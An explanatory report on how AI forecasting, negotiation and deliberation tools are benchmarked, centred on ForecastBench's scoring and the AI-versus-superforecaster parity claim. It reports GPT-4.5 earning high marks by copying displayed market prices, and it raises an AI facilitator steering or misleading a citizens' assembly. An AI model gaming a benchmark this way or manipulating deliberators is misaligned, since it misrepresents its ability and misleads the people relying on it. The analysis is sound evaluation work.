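# Measuring how well AI systems forecast, negotiate and deliberate, and whether they are ready to advise decision-makers

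## What is being measured, and for what kind of tool

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how likely an event is, bargain over a price and draft a statement for people who disagree. Researchers test these abilities with benchmarks, sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. The tests matter outside research because governments and companies have begun to take advice from these systems and some of the scores have risen quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, people the Good Judgment programme selected for their unusually accurate forecasts. How relevant such a result is to an advisory role depends on what the test measured and what the tool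 would be used for.

### Three tools

A forecasting tool tells a ministry how likely future events are. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how one might work in *Design sketches* (2026). An official types a question in ordinary words, such as how good British AI will be in two years. Nobody could score an answer to that, so the program turns it into several precise questions that later events can settle. For each one, it looks up how often comparable events have happened, searches for other relevant information and estimates a probability. It then reports the results in a form that suits the official and explains where the precise questions may not capture what the official meant.

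Commercial products already do much of this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a 2026 trial of a product from the company FutureSearch, which had to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the program had started three subagents (additional AI workers that each do part of the research) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7% and gave its reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, trials and approvals leave little time, few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness, and the country has no routine count of colds that could confirm a halving. A scaffold is the program around the model that makes it search, split the question and combine the answers.

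Governments are plausible customers for AI forecasting tools. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ynetnews' *Inside Israel’s AI system built to predict the future* describes a unit in Israel's science ministry that uses AI to produce foresight assessments for other ministries. Britain had earlier used human forecasters. From 2020 onwards, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts on an internal website called Cosmic Bazaar, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*.

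A negotiation tool either prepares its principal (the person or body it works for) or bargains on the principal's behalf. If two governments were negotiating over a shared river, a preparatory tool would ask one side's officials what they need, work out the worst terms they should accept, and rehearse offers against a simulated counterpart. A bargaining tool would exchange offers with the other government's tool, perhaps through a neutral mediating system that receives confidential information from both sides and proposes terms. These tools are attractive mainly because human negotiators have little time and cannot safely show each other their private information, so they miss deals that both sides would have preferred.

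The remaining tool is a facilitator, which guides a group without taking part in its decision. Suppose a citizens' assembly has to advise a town on a bypass. The system interviews each member privately, identifies where they agree and differ, drafts a statement, collects objections and revises the draft until most members find it acceptable.

### The case for building such benchmarks

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), argue that some applications of AI reduce the dangers that others create, so the order in which they arrive matters a great deal. A system for verifying treaties helps less if it comes after the arms race it could have prevented. Benchmarks can change the order, because a metric tends to speed up the applications it measures. This is mainly because an automatic score allows rapid automated learning, as when AlphaGo,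 the program that mastered the board game Go, improved by playing against itself. A published score also gives developers a target. They suggest, for example, that someone who wants better automated negotiation tools might invest in benchmarks that grade the tools' performance.

The argument is stronger for some of the three abilities than for others. In a bargaining game with fixed payoffs, a program can score itself thousands of times an hour. Forecasts also get a clear score, but only once the outcome is known. Deliberation has no automatic score, so people have to judge it, and a benchmark serves mainly as a target.

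Others have called for the same work. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden wanted forecasting benchmarks because they can inspire effort for a long time and because they show AI companies and governments what such systems will soon be able to do. He was unsure about the second reason, since people may go by a gut impression of how clever a model is. Zershaaneh Qureshi's careers guide for 80,000 Hours, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), lists designing evaluations among the jobs that would help most. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the Washington think tank SCSP, proposed that the US government set shared standards for data on geopolitical events, use the data to train and test models, and then build a suite of models to assist its analysts.

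Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, offered about $8–10 million for AI forecasting and sound reasoning in its *Request for Proposals*. It hoped that public, regularly updated results would start a "race to the top" among developers. For forecasting, it preferred benchmarks of how relevant the tools are to decisions, and asked anyone proposing another test of accuracy to make a strong case for it. In February 2026, the funder announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would support fewer of the proposals than it had planned.

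One objection to this work is that companies may build these tools anyway, since accurate forecasts make money. 80,000 Hours replies that the market pays much less for forecasts that aren't useful to traders, and that having the tools a little earlier could matter. Another objection is that better forecasting may also make AI systems better at planning, including in ways that threaten people. 80,000 Hours replies that small projects add little to the billions already going into AI. These replies are in tension, because a project too small to speed up dangerous skills may not speed up helpful ones either. They are compatible only if the benchmark covers something that general AI development neglects, which is a reason to prioritize testing relevance and use over raw accuracy.

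Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves warn that coordination tools could help "small cliques" gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. They add that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or lock people into choices before they are wise enough to make them. 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon and recommends wide access to the tools, so that no single group gains a dangerous lead. That may be right, but we can't tell from a benchmark score, because a program that finds good bargains will find them for a cartel as readily as for two governments trying to avoid a war.

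### The model, the tool and the decision

A test can measure a model's ability, the performance of the whole tool, or the quality of the decisions that people make with it. Readers of published scores often have to work out which of these the test measured.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, has separate leaderboards for models and tools. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains that the Baseline leaderboard ranks models with no scaffold, extra training or outside tools, while the Tournament leaderboard allows any enhancement. The gap can be large. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reported that the five best scaffolded bots in an autumn 2025 tournament beat their plain models by 5 to 11 points per question, on a score that compares each forecaster with the others. Plain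 models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the review estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of model progress (the full range is roughly six to twelve months). In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put plain models about six months behind scaffolded ones. A ministry that reads only model scores will therefore underestimate the tools it could buy. A tool's score, however, applies only to that particular scaffold around that particular model.

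Neither score measures what happens when the answer reaches an official, who may ignore a good probability, trust a bad one, or have asked the wrong question. Forethought warns that people who trust such tools too much could make worse decisions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by someone who works with the forecasting company Preseen, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be a bigger challenge than producing accurate ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* is about one contested kind of forecast, but its point about justification applies more widely. A policymaker who acts on a probability has to be able to explain it to the people it affects, and a record of accuracy does not provide that explanation.

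To measure a tool's effect on decisions, researchers have to compare people who have the tool with people who do not. Such trials take longer and cost more than scoring a model, which helps explain why leaderboards are more common. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) identifies a further problem, which arises even before any official uses the tool: it is difficult to extrapolate from performance in an evaluation to forecasting in the real world.

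### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, as Bastani and colleagues point out, and someone with perfect foresight gets 0.

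The squaring is what makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A rule that used the plain difference between forecast and outcome would encourage the same forecaster to exaggerate, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a rule a proper scoring rule if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe.

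A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single number. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For example, three forecasters might each predict flooding in 100 districts, of which 20 will flood.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Brier score |
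|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for every district | 20 of 100 flooded | 0.16 |
| B | 60% for 20 districts, 10% for 80 | 12 of the 20 flooded, and 8 of the 80 | 0.12 |
| C | 60% for 20 districts, 40% for 80 | all of the 20 flooded, and none of the 80 | 0.16 |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding where to send pumps. C separates the districts without a mistake, but its probabilities are far off. Both have a Brier score of 0.16. The score equals the variance of the outcomes (here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. A has neither penalty nor credit, B has a credit of 0.04, and C has a penalty and a credit of 0.16 each. A ministry that knew C's record could correct the forecasts by reading 60% as near certainty, but no adjustment to A's forecasts would show which districts were in danger.

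Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, evaluates accuracy, calibration and discrimination in FutureEval, its benchmark for AI systems. Superforecasters stood out in discrimination, the ability to tell events from non-events. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could do this 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

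A tool with a better Brier score does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a ministry can spend 1 million on barriers that would prevent a 10 million flood loss. Buying them is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flood is above 10%. If a tool gives 30% when the right probability is 60%, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.09, but the error does no harm because the ministry buys the barriers either way. If it gives 8% when the right probability is 12%, its expected score worsens by only 0.0016, but the ministry doesn't buy the barriers and is 0.2 million worse off on average. Coefficient Giving similarly notes that a candidate's chance of winning an election can move from 45% to 60% without giving most people a reason to act differently.

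Forecasting still has the firmest ground truth of the three abilities, because forecasts can be checked against events. But this works only for precise questions, and only once the outcome is known. Nobody can score the 7% forecast for colds before 2040, and perhaps not even then if no one has counted colds. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden expected there to be no outcome data to train on for forecasts more than a year out, and proposed relying on human feedback, informed by what works for shorter-range forecasts.

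### Scoring a bargain

A seller will not accept less than 60 for a machine, because another customer has offered that much. A buyer will pay up to 100, because the next best machine costs that much. These limits are their reservation values, the worst deals each should accept given what happens without an agreement. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off, and the difference of 40 is the surplus. At a price of 70, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30; at 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5.

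The share of talks that end in a deal is a poor measure of either side's skill. Suppose a seller should accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay up to 100. A program that bargains for the seller and accepts every offer will sell at 61, gaining only 1 of the 40 available, and will also sell at 55, when the seller would do better to walk away. If the buyer's limit is instead 50, no price suits both and the right result is no deal. So if two of ten talks have no room for agreement, a program that closes eight may be better than one that closes ten. A useful test measures how much surplus the parties created, how they divided it, and whether they walked away when they should have.

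When price is the only issue, every deal between 60 and 100 is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other. This changes when the parties also negotiate a delivery date. If early delivery costs the seller 5 more and is worth 15 more to the buyer, ordinary delivery at a price of 80 gains each party 20, while early delivery at 90 gains each 25. The first deal wastes 10 that the parties could have shared, and they could discover this only by learning what the other cared about. Much of the skill in negotiation is in learning this, and a test where price is the only issue cannot measure it.

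The designer of these tests sets each party's reservation value and can therefore compute the best available deal. In real talks nobody has all that information, because the principal may not know its own limit and the parties have reasons to misstate theirs. Suppose a seller would accept 60, a buyer would pay up to 100, and a mediator splits the difference. An honest seller gets 80, while one who claims to need 75 gets 87.5. If the buyer's true limit were 70, the same lie would prevent a deal. Results also depend on the counterpart, unlike the accuracy of a rainfall forecast, so a program that does well against someone who concedes easily may do badly against a hard bargainer. Finally, the surplus counts only gains to the negotiating parties. Two firms that agree to raise prices create a surplus for themselves at their customers' expense, and they would get full marks on a test that scores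 joint gains.

### Scoring a discussion

If the town builds its bypass, traffic counts will eventually show whether journeys became shorter, but not whether that was worth the loss of a meadow, which may be what the assembly was arguing about. No later event settles who was right about that, so researchers measure other things.

One measure is endorsement, where members say whether they accept the final statement or whether they prefer it to a rival draft. A statement that the town needs both good roads and green space may win every vote without deciding anything. Averages also hide which members are unhappy with the result. If nine of twelve members rate a draft 6 out of 7 and three rate it 1, its mean is 4.75, which is higher than the mean of a draft that all twelve rate 4.

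Researchers can also ask participants for their opinions before and after a deliberation. If their opinions converge, participants may have heard good arguments or grown tired of disagreeing, or an AI facilitator, if there was one, may have steered them. The size of the change does not show which of these caused it.

Equal participation is easier to count. In a group of twelve, an equal share of the talking is about 8%, and software can report how far each member's share is from that. But a quiet member may have made the remark that changed the draft, and a facilitator can give everyone the same number of minutes while leaving one side's objections out of the summary.

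Retained evidence comes closest to a ground truth, because the organisers can supply the evidence themselves. If they give each of the twelve members two facts that nobody else has, they can check how many of the 24 appear in the final text. Every fact counts equally, so a summary that keeps 23 and drops the one that mattered still scores well.

The factual part of a dispute allows a firmer test. Coefficient Giving asked for experiments on how much better informed people are after using an AI model, and Finnveden suggested checking whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with a model. In the assembly, members would take a short quiz on traffic, costs and wildlife before and after the discussion. If their opinions converge while their answers get worse, the organisers have reason to suspect that the facilitator misled the members.

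## ForecastBench: models, superforecasters and market prices

The claim that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters rests largely on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run since 2024. All its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. ForecastBench issues a new set of questions every two weeks. A program checks for outcomes every night, rescores the forecasts and updates the public leaderboards.

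### The questions and the people

Half of the questions in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) come from data series. For example, a template turns the monthly number of protests in Niger into a question about whether the number will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Other series cover stock prices, inflation expectations and sporting records. Entrants give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half of the questions come from four platforms where people already bet on the answers or estimate them: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

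FRI calls the two kinds dataset questions and market questions. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before, which suits language models very well.

Entrants on the Tournament leaderboard see the crowd's forecast for every market question. This forecast is the market price on the day the program assembled the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. In the first version of the benchmark, entrants could leave a market question blank and receive the crowd's forecast as their answer. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some people would find this too generous, but they did not want anyone to gain an advantage by copying prices from the platforms' websites.

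The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. FRI recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. They had nine days and worked alone for roughly the first half. After that they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and FRI treats the median as the superforecasters' answer. FRI also asked 500 members of the public to answer 20 questions each in a one-hour survey.

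A new AI system first appears on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, once at least 225 of its questions have resolved. This typically takes about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). After 50 days the system joins the Tournament leaderboard, which gives market and dataset questions equal weight. The institute thinks the early rankings are robust, but they have changed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one of them still did by 13 April. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, but anyone could check these rankings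 on the public leaderboard.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters and the current models have no questions in common, and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. FRI therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions it uses the market's own accuracy as the measure of how hard each question was. The exact rule is in the benchmark's public code, which Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through in a pseudonymous and unreviewed analysis. For each question, the program subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's:

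adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)²

Here f is the forecaster's probability, m is the market price on the day forecasts were due, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero means the forecaster matched the market. Suppose two events both happened. On the first, the market price was 90% and a forecaster gave 80%, so the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. On the second, the market price was 30% and a different forecaster gave 40%, so the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. The second forecaster gets the better score for improving on the market, despite being further from the actual outcome.

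Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.02 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.03 on questions from 2026. FRI would then estimate that the new model is 0.01 better than the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question.

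This works only if the old model is equally good in both years. But its knowledge goes out of date, so it does worse on the later questions. Those questions then look harder than they are, and the new model gets too much credit. According to Dominus, FRI limits the problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. But the comparison with 2024 then has to go through more intermediate models each year, which is one reason to trust it less over time.

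Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the results on a new scale, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, scores 50. A forecaster who gave 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that did not would score 70. With 51% and 49% instead, the forecaster would score only 51 despite being on the right side of every question, so the index does not measure the share of questions a forecaster got right.

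Kučinskas and colleagues also claimed that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest forecasts. A reader objected that on a single question the index reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which encourages forecasters to give more extreme probabilities than they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction but explained that it does not affect the ranking, because the index and the Brier score put forecasters in the same order. Over hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate also becomes very small. Before showing an adjusted score on this scale, the program adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, a constant that affects how the published numbers should be read.

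### Results from 2024 to July 2026

Superforecasters led in every overall comparison that FRI published up to March 2026, but their margin shrank. The table shows overall Brier scores, with the index in brackets. The 2024 scores are unadjusted because all forecasters answered the same questions.

| Reported | Superforecasters | Best AI entry | Gap on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 (69.0) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122 (65.1) | 3.9 |
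| October 2025 | 0.081 (71.5) | GPT-4.5, 0.101 (68.2) | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 (70.6) | Cassi AI's ensemble and xAI's Grok 4.20, 0.103 (67.9) | 2.7 |

The superforecasters' score changes from row to row, even though they made no new forecasts after July 2024, because more of their questions resolved over time, FRI changed its scoring method, and the added constant changes with the pool of questions. The gaps between scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves, though still only a rough guide.

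In 2024 the best AI entry, which had seen the market prices, did about as well as the median of the public survey, which scored 0.121. The best entry without the prices scored 0.136. Recent news articles did not improve the results. Many of the market questions were still open, so Karger and colleagues provisionally scored forecasts on them against the crowd's latest estimate, which rewards agreement with the crowd whether or not the crowd is right.

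By October 2025 the public's median had fallen from second place to 22nd. However, Bastani and colleagues found it odd that GPT-4.5, released that February, ranked first on the market questions, ahead of several newer models. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices displayed in the questions. It had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Prediction markets are accurate, so copying their prices earned a good score, but it gave little evidence of the model's ability to forecast. Copying the current price would have been better still, because the displayed price was ten days old.

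Forecasts of when AI would catch up with superforecasters were slightly too late. In October 2025, a linear extrapolation of the results gave a date of November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, the same method gave May 2027. The median superforecaster in an FRI survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and a system from the company Cassi AI passed them on market questions on 29 June.

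Cassi's program splits each question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and filters out what is irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. A reader of Bastani and colleagues had complained that FRI was comparing single models with the median of a human crowd, which tends to beat most of the crowd's members. That complaint applies much less now that an ensemble is at the top.

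FRI published its parity claim in July, after testing each leading system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so FRI called these systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

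A high p-value is only weak evidence that two forecasters are equal, because it can mean either that the gap is small or that there is too little data to detect it. In 2024 the superforecasters and the models had answered the same questions, so the luck of drawing hard or easy ones largely cancelled out, and a gap of 0.026 was significant (p < 0.001). By 2026 the comparison no longer had that advantage, and half of the superforecasters' overall score now depends on just 57 resolved market questions, by Dominus's count. The resulting uncertainty makes it easier for a model to be statistically indistinguishable from them. To demonstrate parity, FRI would need to choose a margin in advance, such as one point on the index, and show that the true gap is very probably smaller than that.

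FRI acknowledged much of this in its post. It warned that the comparison with 2024 relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also counted 17 entries above the superforecasters on the preliminary board and expected many of them to stay ahead on dataset questions. "Likely parity" seems a fair reading of the trend and the scores together, though the p-values alone would not justify it.

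Coverage of the parity result has not always included the caveats. In September Hindustan Times reported the result without mentioning that the human forecasts were two years old. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and named ForecastBench as an example.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after FRI's post, mainly objects that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with people's forecasts from 2024. This is correct, and FRI says the same. It would matter most if superforecasters had improved since then, for instance by using AI in their research, as many top forecasters now do according to Telling the Future. The parity claim would then still be true of superforecasters as they worked in 2024, but a ministry choosing whom to hire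 would need to know how they work now. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but the July parity claim and the press reports that followed it depend on the 2024 round.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", when earlier research shows teams outperform individuals. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues describe a group stage, lasting about half of the nine days, in which participants could read and discuss each other's forecasts. But each question had only about eight forecasters, whereas Good Judgment says even its most basic commissions have 16 or more, with critics assigned to challenge the forecasts and a method for combining them. The 2024 round probably underestimated what a well-run team can do, though nobody has measured by how much.

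Clients can also ask a team to update its forecast as news arrives, but ForecastBench gives no credit for this. AI entrants, too, get only one attempt at each market question. It is unclear whether this restriction hurts people or AI systems more, since a program can easily rerun a forecast every hour, but people may be better at judging which news should change a forecast.

ForecastBench's questions also differ from those Good Judgment's clients ask, which concern emerging risks and unusual political situations where data are scarce. Some of the benchmark's market questions are closer to looking up a figure in a table, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Most of the forecasts that have resolved so far cover only a short period. Developers now know the templates and sources behind the dataset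 questions and can tune their systems to them, whereas they were new to the superforecasters in 2024. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, while many clients want a range of outcomes with probabilities and reasons.

These are good reasons not to extend the parity claim to a ministry's hardest questions, but they do not show that superforecasters would still win on them. Good Judgment reports that it has not found language models equal to its forecasters in its client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no figures. It also cited Metaculus's finding that professional forecasters had led the models "by a large margin" in each of the site's quarterly competitions. But by the summer 2026 tournament, that lead was no longer statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

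Good Judgment also argued that the leading systems might be repackaging market prices, as GPT-4.5 had done, and that FRI's July post did not mention the problem. Good Judgment cited a Financial Times test of an AI system on past US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, and in explaining one forecast it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". By contrast, before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, when the market was in the low 90s.

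That example is less impressive than it sounds. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score for that decision was 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained less than a hundredth of a point by being certain. The Federal Reserve makes only a handful of such decisions a year, and many would be needed to show that a forecaster reliably beats the market. The Financial Times test does show how an AI system can produce a respectable record by following a good market. ForecastBench's own data can partly show whether its top systems do the same.

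### What repeating the price would score

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score on market questions by repeating the displayed price, and calls this score the copier line. A forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero by definition. Adding the constant, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026, gives an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3. The displayed price is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 over 3,175 resolved questions, against 0.0767 for the price on the due date. Adding this difference of 0.0076 to the constant lowers the index to 70.93.

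| Forecast on market questions | Adjusted score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed price, repeated | 0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

The formulas match the details FRI has published. Bastani and colleagues state that the market's Brier score determines the difficulty of market questions, and Kučinskas and colleagues define the index in the same way. Neither post gives the constant or the day whose price is used. Dominus took those details from the code and reports that FRI confirmed the reason for the choice of day, which is that entrants on the Tournament leaderboard have search tools, so it is appropriate to score them against the latest price. Adding 0.0769 to the two adjusted scores and converting the results also reproduces the published leaderboard figures of 75.6 for the superforecasters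 and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

Cassi's score is too high for a system that only copies market prices. Even a program that fetched the live price on the due date would have scored only 72.3. Unless it was lucky, Cassi therefore adds something to the price, but it may well start from the price and correct it. The name of its March entry, "ensemble_2_crowdadj", suggests such an adjustment. The superforecasters used prices too. Their question set displayed them, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Any objection to Cassi starting from the price therefore also applies to the superforecasters.

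Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price, each on at least 50 resolved market questions, and found 442 significantly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Those results would be convincing if they were the only two tests, but with 527 tests some entries will look good by luck. Dominus therefore applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Under this correction, a single winner among 527 would need a p-value of about 0.0001. No entry passed, so no human or AI forecaster on the leaderboard has been shown to beat the market price.

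Dominus's post repeatedly and mistakenly describes this test as a comparison with the price that forecasters "were shown". The test uses adjusted scores, which measure every entry against the price on the due date, a more accurate price that was not in the question set. Measured against the displayed price, every entry would look better by about 0.0076. A rough calculation from the published interval then puts the p-value for Cassi's system at about 0.0004, which is stronger evidence but still does not meet the threshold set by the correction. The main conclusion probably holds, but the count of 442 losers is too high for the comparison that the post describes.

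Dominus also argues that readers can take the two uncorrected p-values at face value, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis began. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, since FRI chose them as the benchmark in 2024, before it had any results. But FRI singled out Cassi's system because it had come top on market questions, out of hundreds of entries and on largely the same data, so its p-value still reflects the luck involved in coming first. The evidence that superforecasters beat the market may therefore be about as good as the evidence that Cassi's system does, despite the superforecasters' weaker p-value. Neither is strong, and the gap between the two scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

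Index scores from different months are not directly comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The index fell because its constant rose by 37%, as the newer questions were harder for the market. In April, Good Judgment converted that month's index scores, 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI entry, back into Brier scores and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's constant, the same forecasts would give a difference of about a third. Adjusted scores do not have this problem, and Dominus recommends quoting them.

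The superforecasters' score could depend on which 57 market questions they happened to answer. Forecasters generally gain most on the market when the price is near 50%, where there is more room to improve on it, so a set with many such questions would make the superforecasters look better. Dominus reweighted their questions to match the mix that AI systems face, and their adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The mix of questions therefore doesn't explain why they are level with Cassi.

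Adding a line for a forecaster that copies the market price would not change the rankings. *Beyond Brier*, an unreviewed preprint that uses ForecastBench data, notes that subtracting the market's score from every entry's score leaves their order the same. It also tried ranking models by a statistic meant to capture what a forecast contributes beyond the price, but this was too noisy to use. Across random halves of the questions, the resulting rankings had a reliability of only 0.22, against 0.87 for the Brier score. Researchers can therefore say what the entries together add to the market more confidently than they can say which model adds most.

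When a test supplies useful information, its scores should be reported beside the score for simply repeating that information. A score of 68 on ForecastBench's market questions is about three points worse than copying the market price. Without that comparison it looks like real skill, since always answering 50% scores 50. Dominus notes that the same problem arises when a test gives a model the passage containing the answer, or gives a medical model the clinical guideline. A ministry can read a market price for free, so a forecasting tool is worth paying for only to the extent that it improves on the price or works where no market exists.

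ForecastBench has some discouraging evidence on the second case for plain models. FRI runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Across 30 such pairs, the median score on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. These models had simple prompts and many are now old, so the score without the price understates what a current system with search tools could do. But the outside entrants, including Cassi, have no paired runs, so it is unknown how far a score like 76.6 would fall on questions that no market covers. FRI's Baseline leaderboard, where models receive no market prices, is the part of the benchmark closest to that situation, but FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard.

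## Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

In its FutureEval benchmark, Metaculus asks people and programs, which it calls bots, the same questions in the same week. So unlike ForecastBench, it doesn't need to adjust for question difficulty.

### How FutureEval works

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) has three parts. A leaderboard ranks AI models given the same fixed prompt. In the bot tournaments, developers enter their own systems and compete for a share of $175,000 a year. The third part is a set of human forecasts from the general Metaculus community and from Pros, whom Metaculus selects for having an excellent record and explaining their reasoning clearly.

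On the leaderboard, each model gets a summary of recent news, forecasts five times and submits a combination of the five answers. The prompt instructs it to state how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each outcome, and to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Even these plain models get more help than ForecastBench's baseline models, which get no news and answer once. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that the leaderboard models could pass the community's combined forecast by April and the Pros by mid-2027. In May they were close to the community but had not passed it, and the best model was still about 16 points behind the Pros.

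The main bot tournament takes place every four months. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the bots a new question every two hours, day and night, and 90 minutes to answer it. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. Metaculus also gave about a third of the questions, drawn at random, to ten professional forecasters, who had three days for each and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots' 90 minutes came at the end of those three days, so neither side had much more recent news than the other.

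Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. Bots may still copy other forecasts, since some developers say their bots look up similar questions and prediction markets. The Pros can look these up too and can use AI in their research, so the comparison is between a team of bots and people with modern tools.

### The peer score and the head-to-head score

Metaculus scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The peer score compares this with the other forecasters:

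peer score = 100 × ln(p / g)

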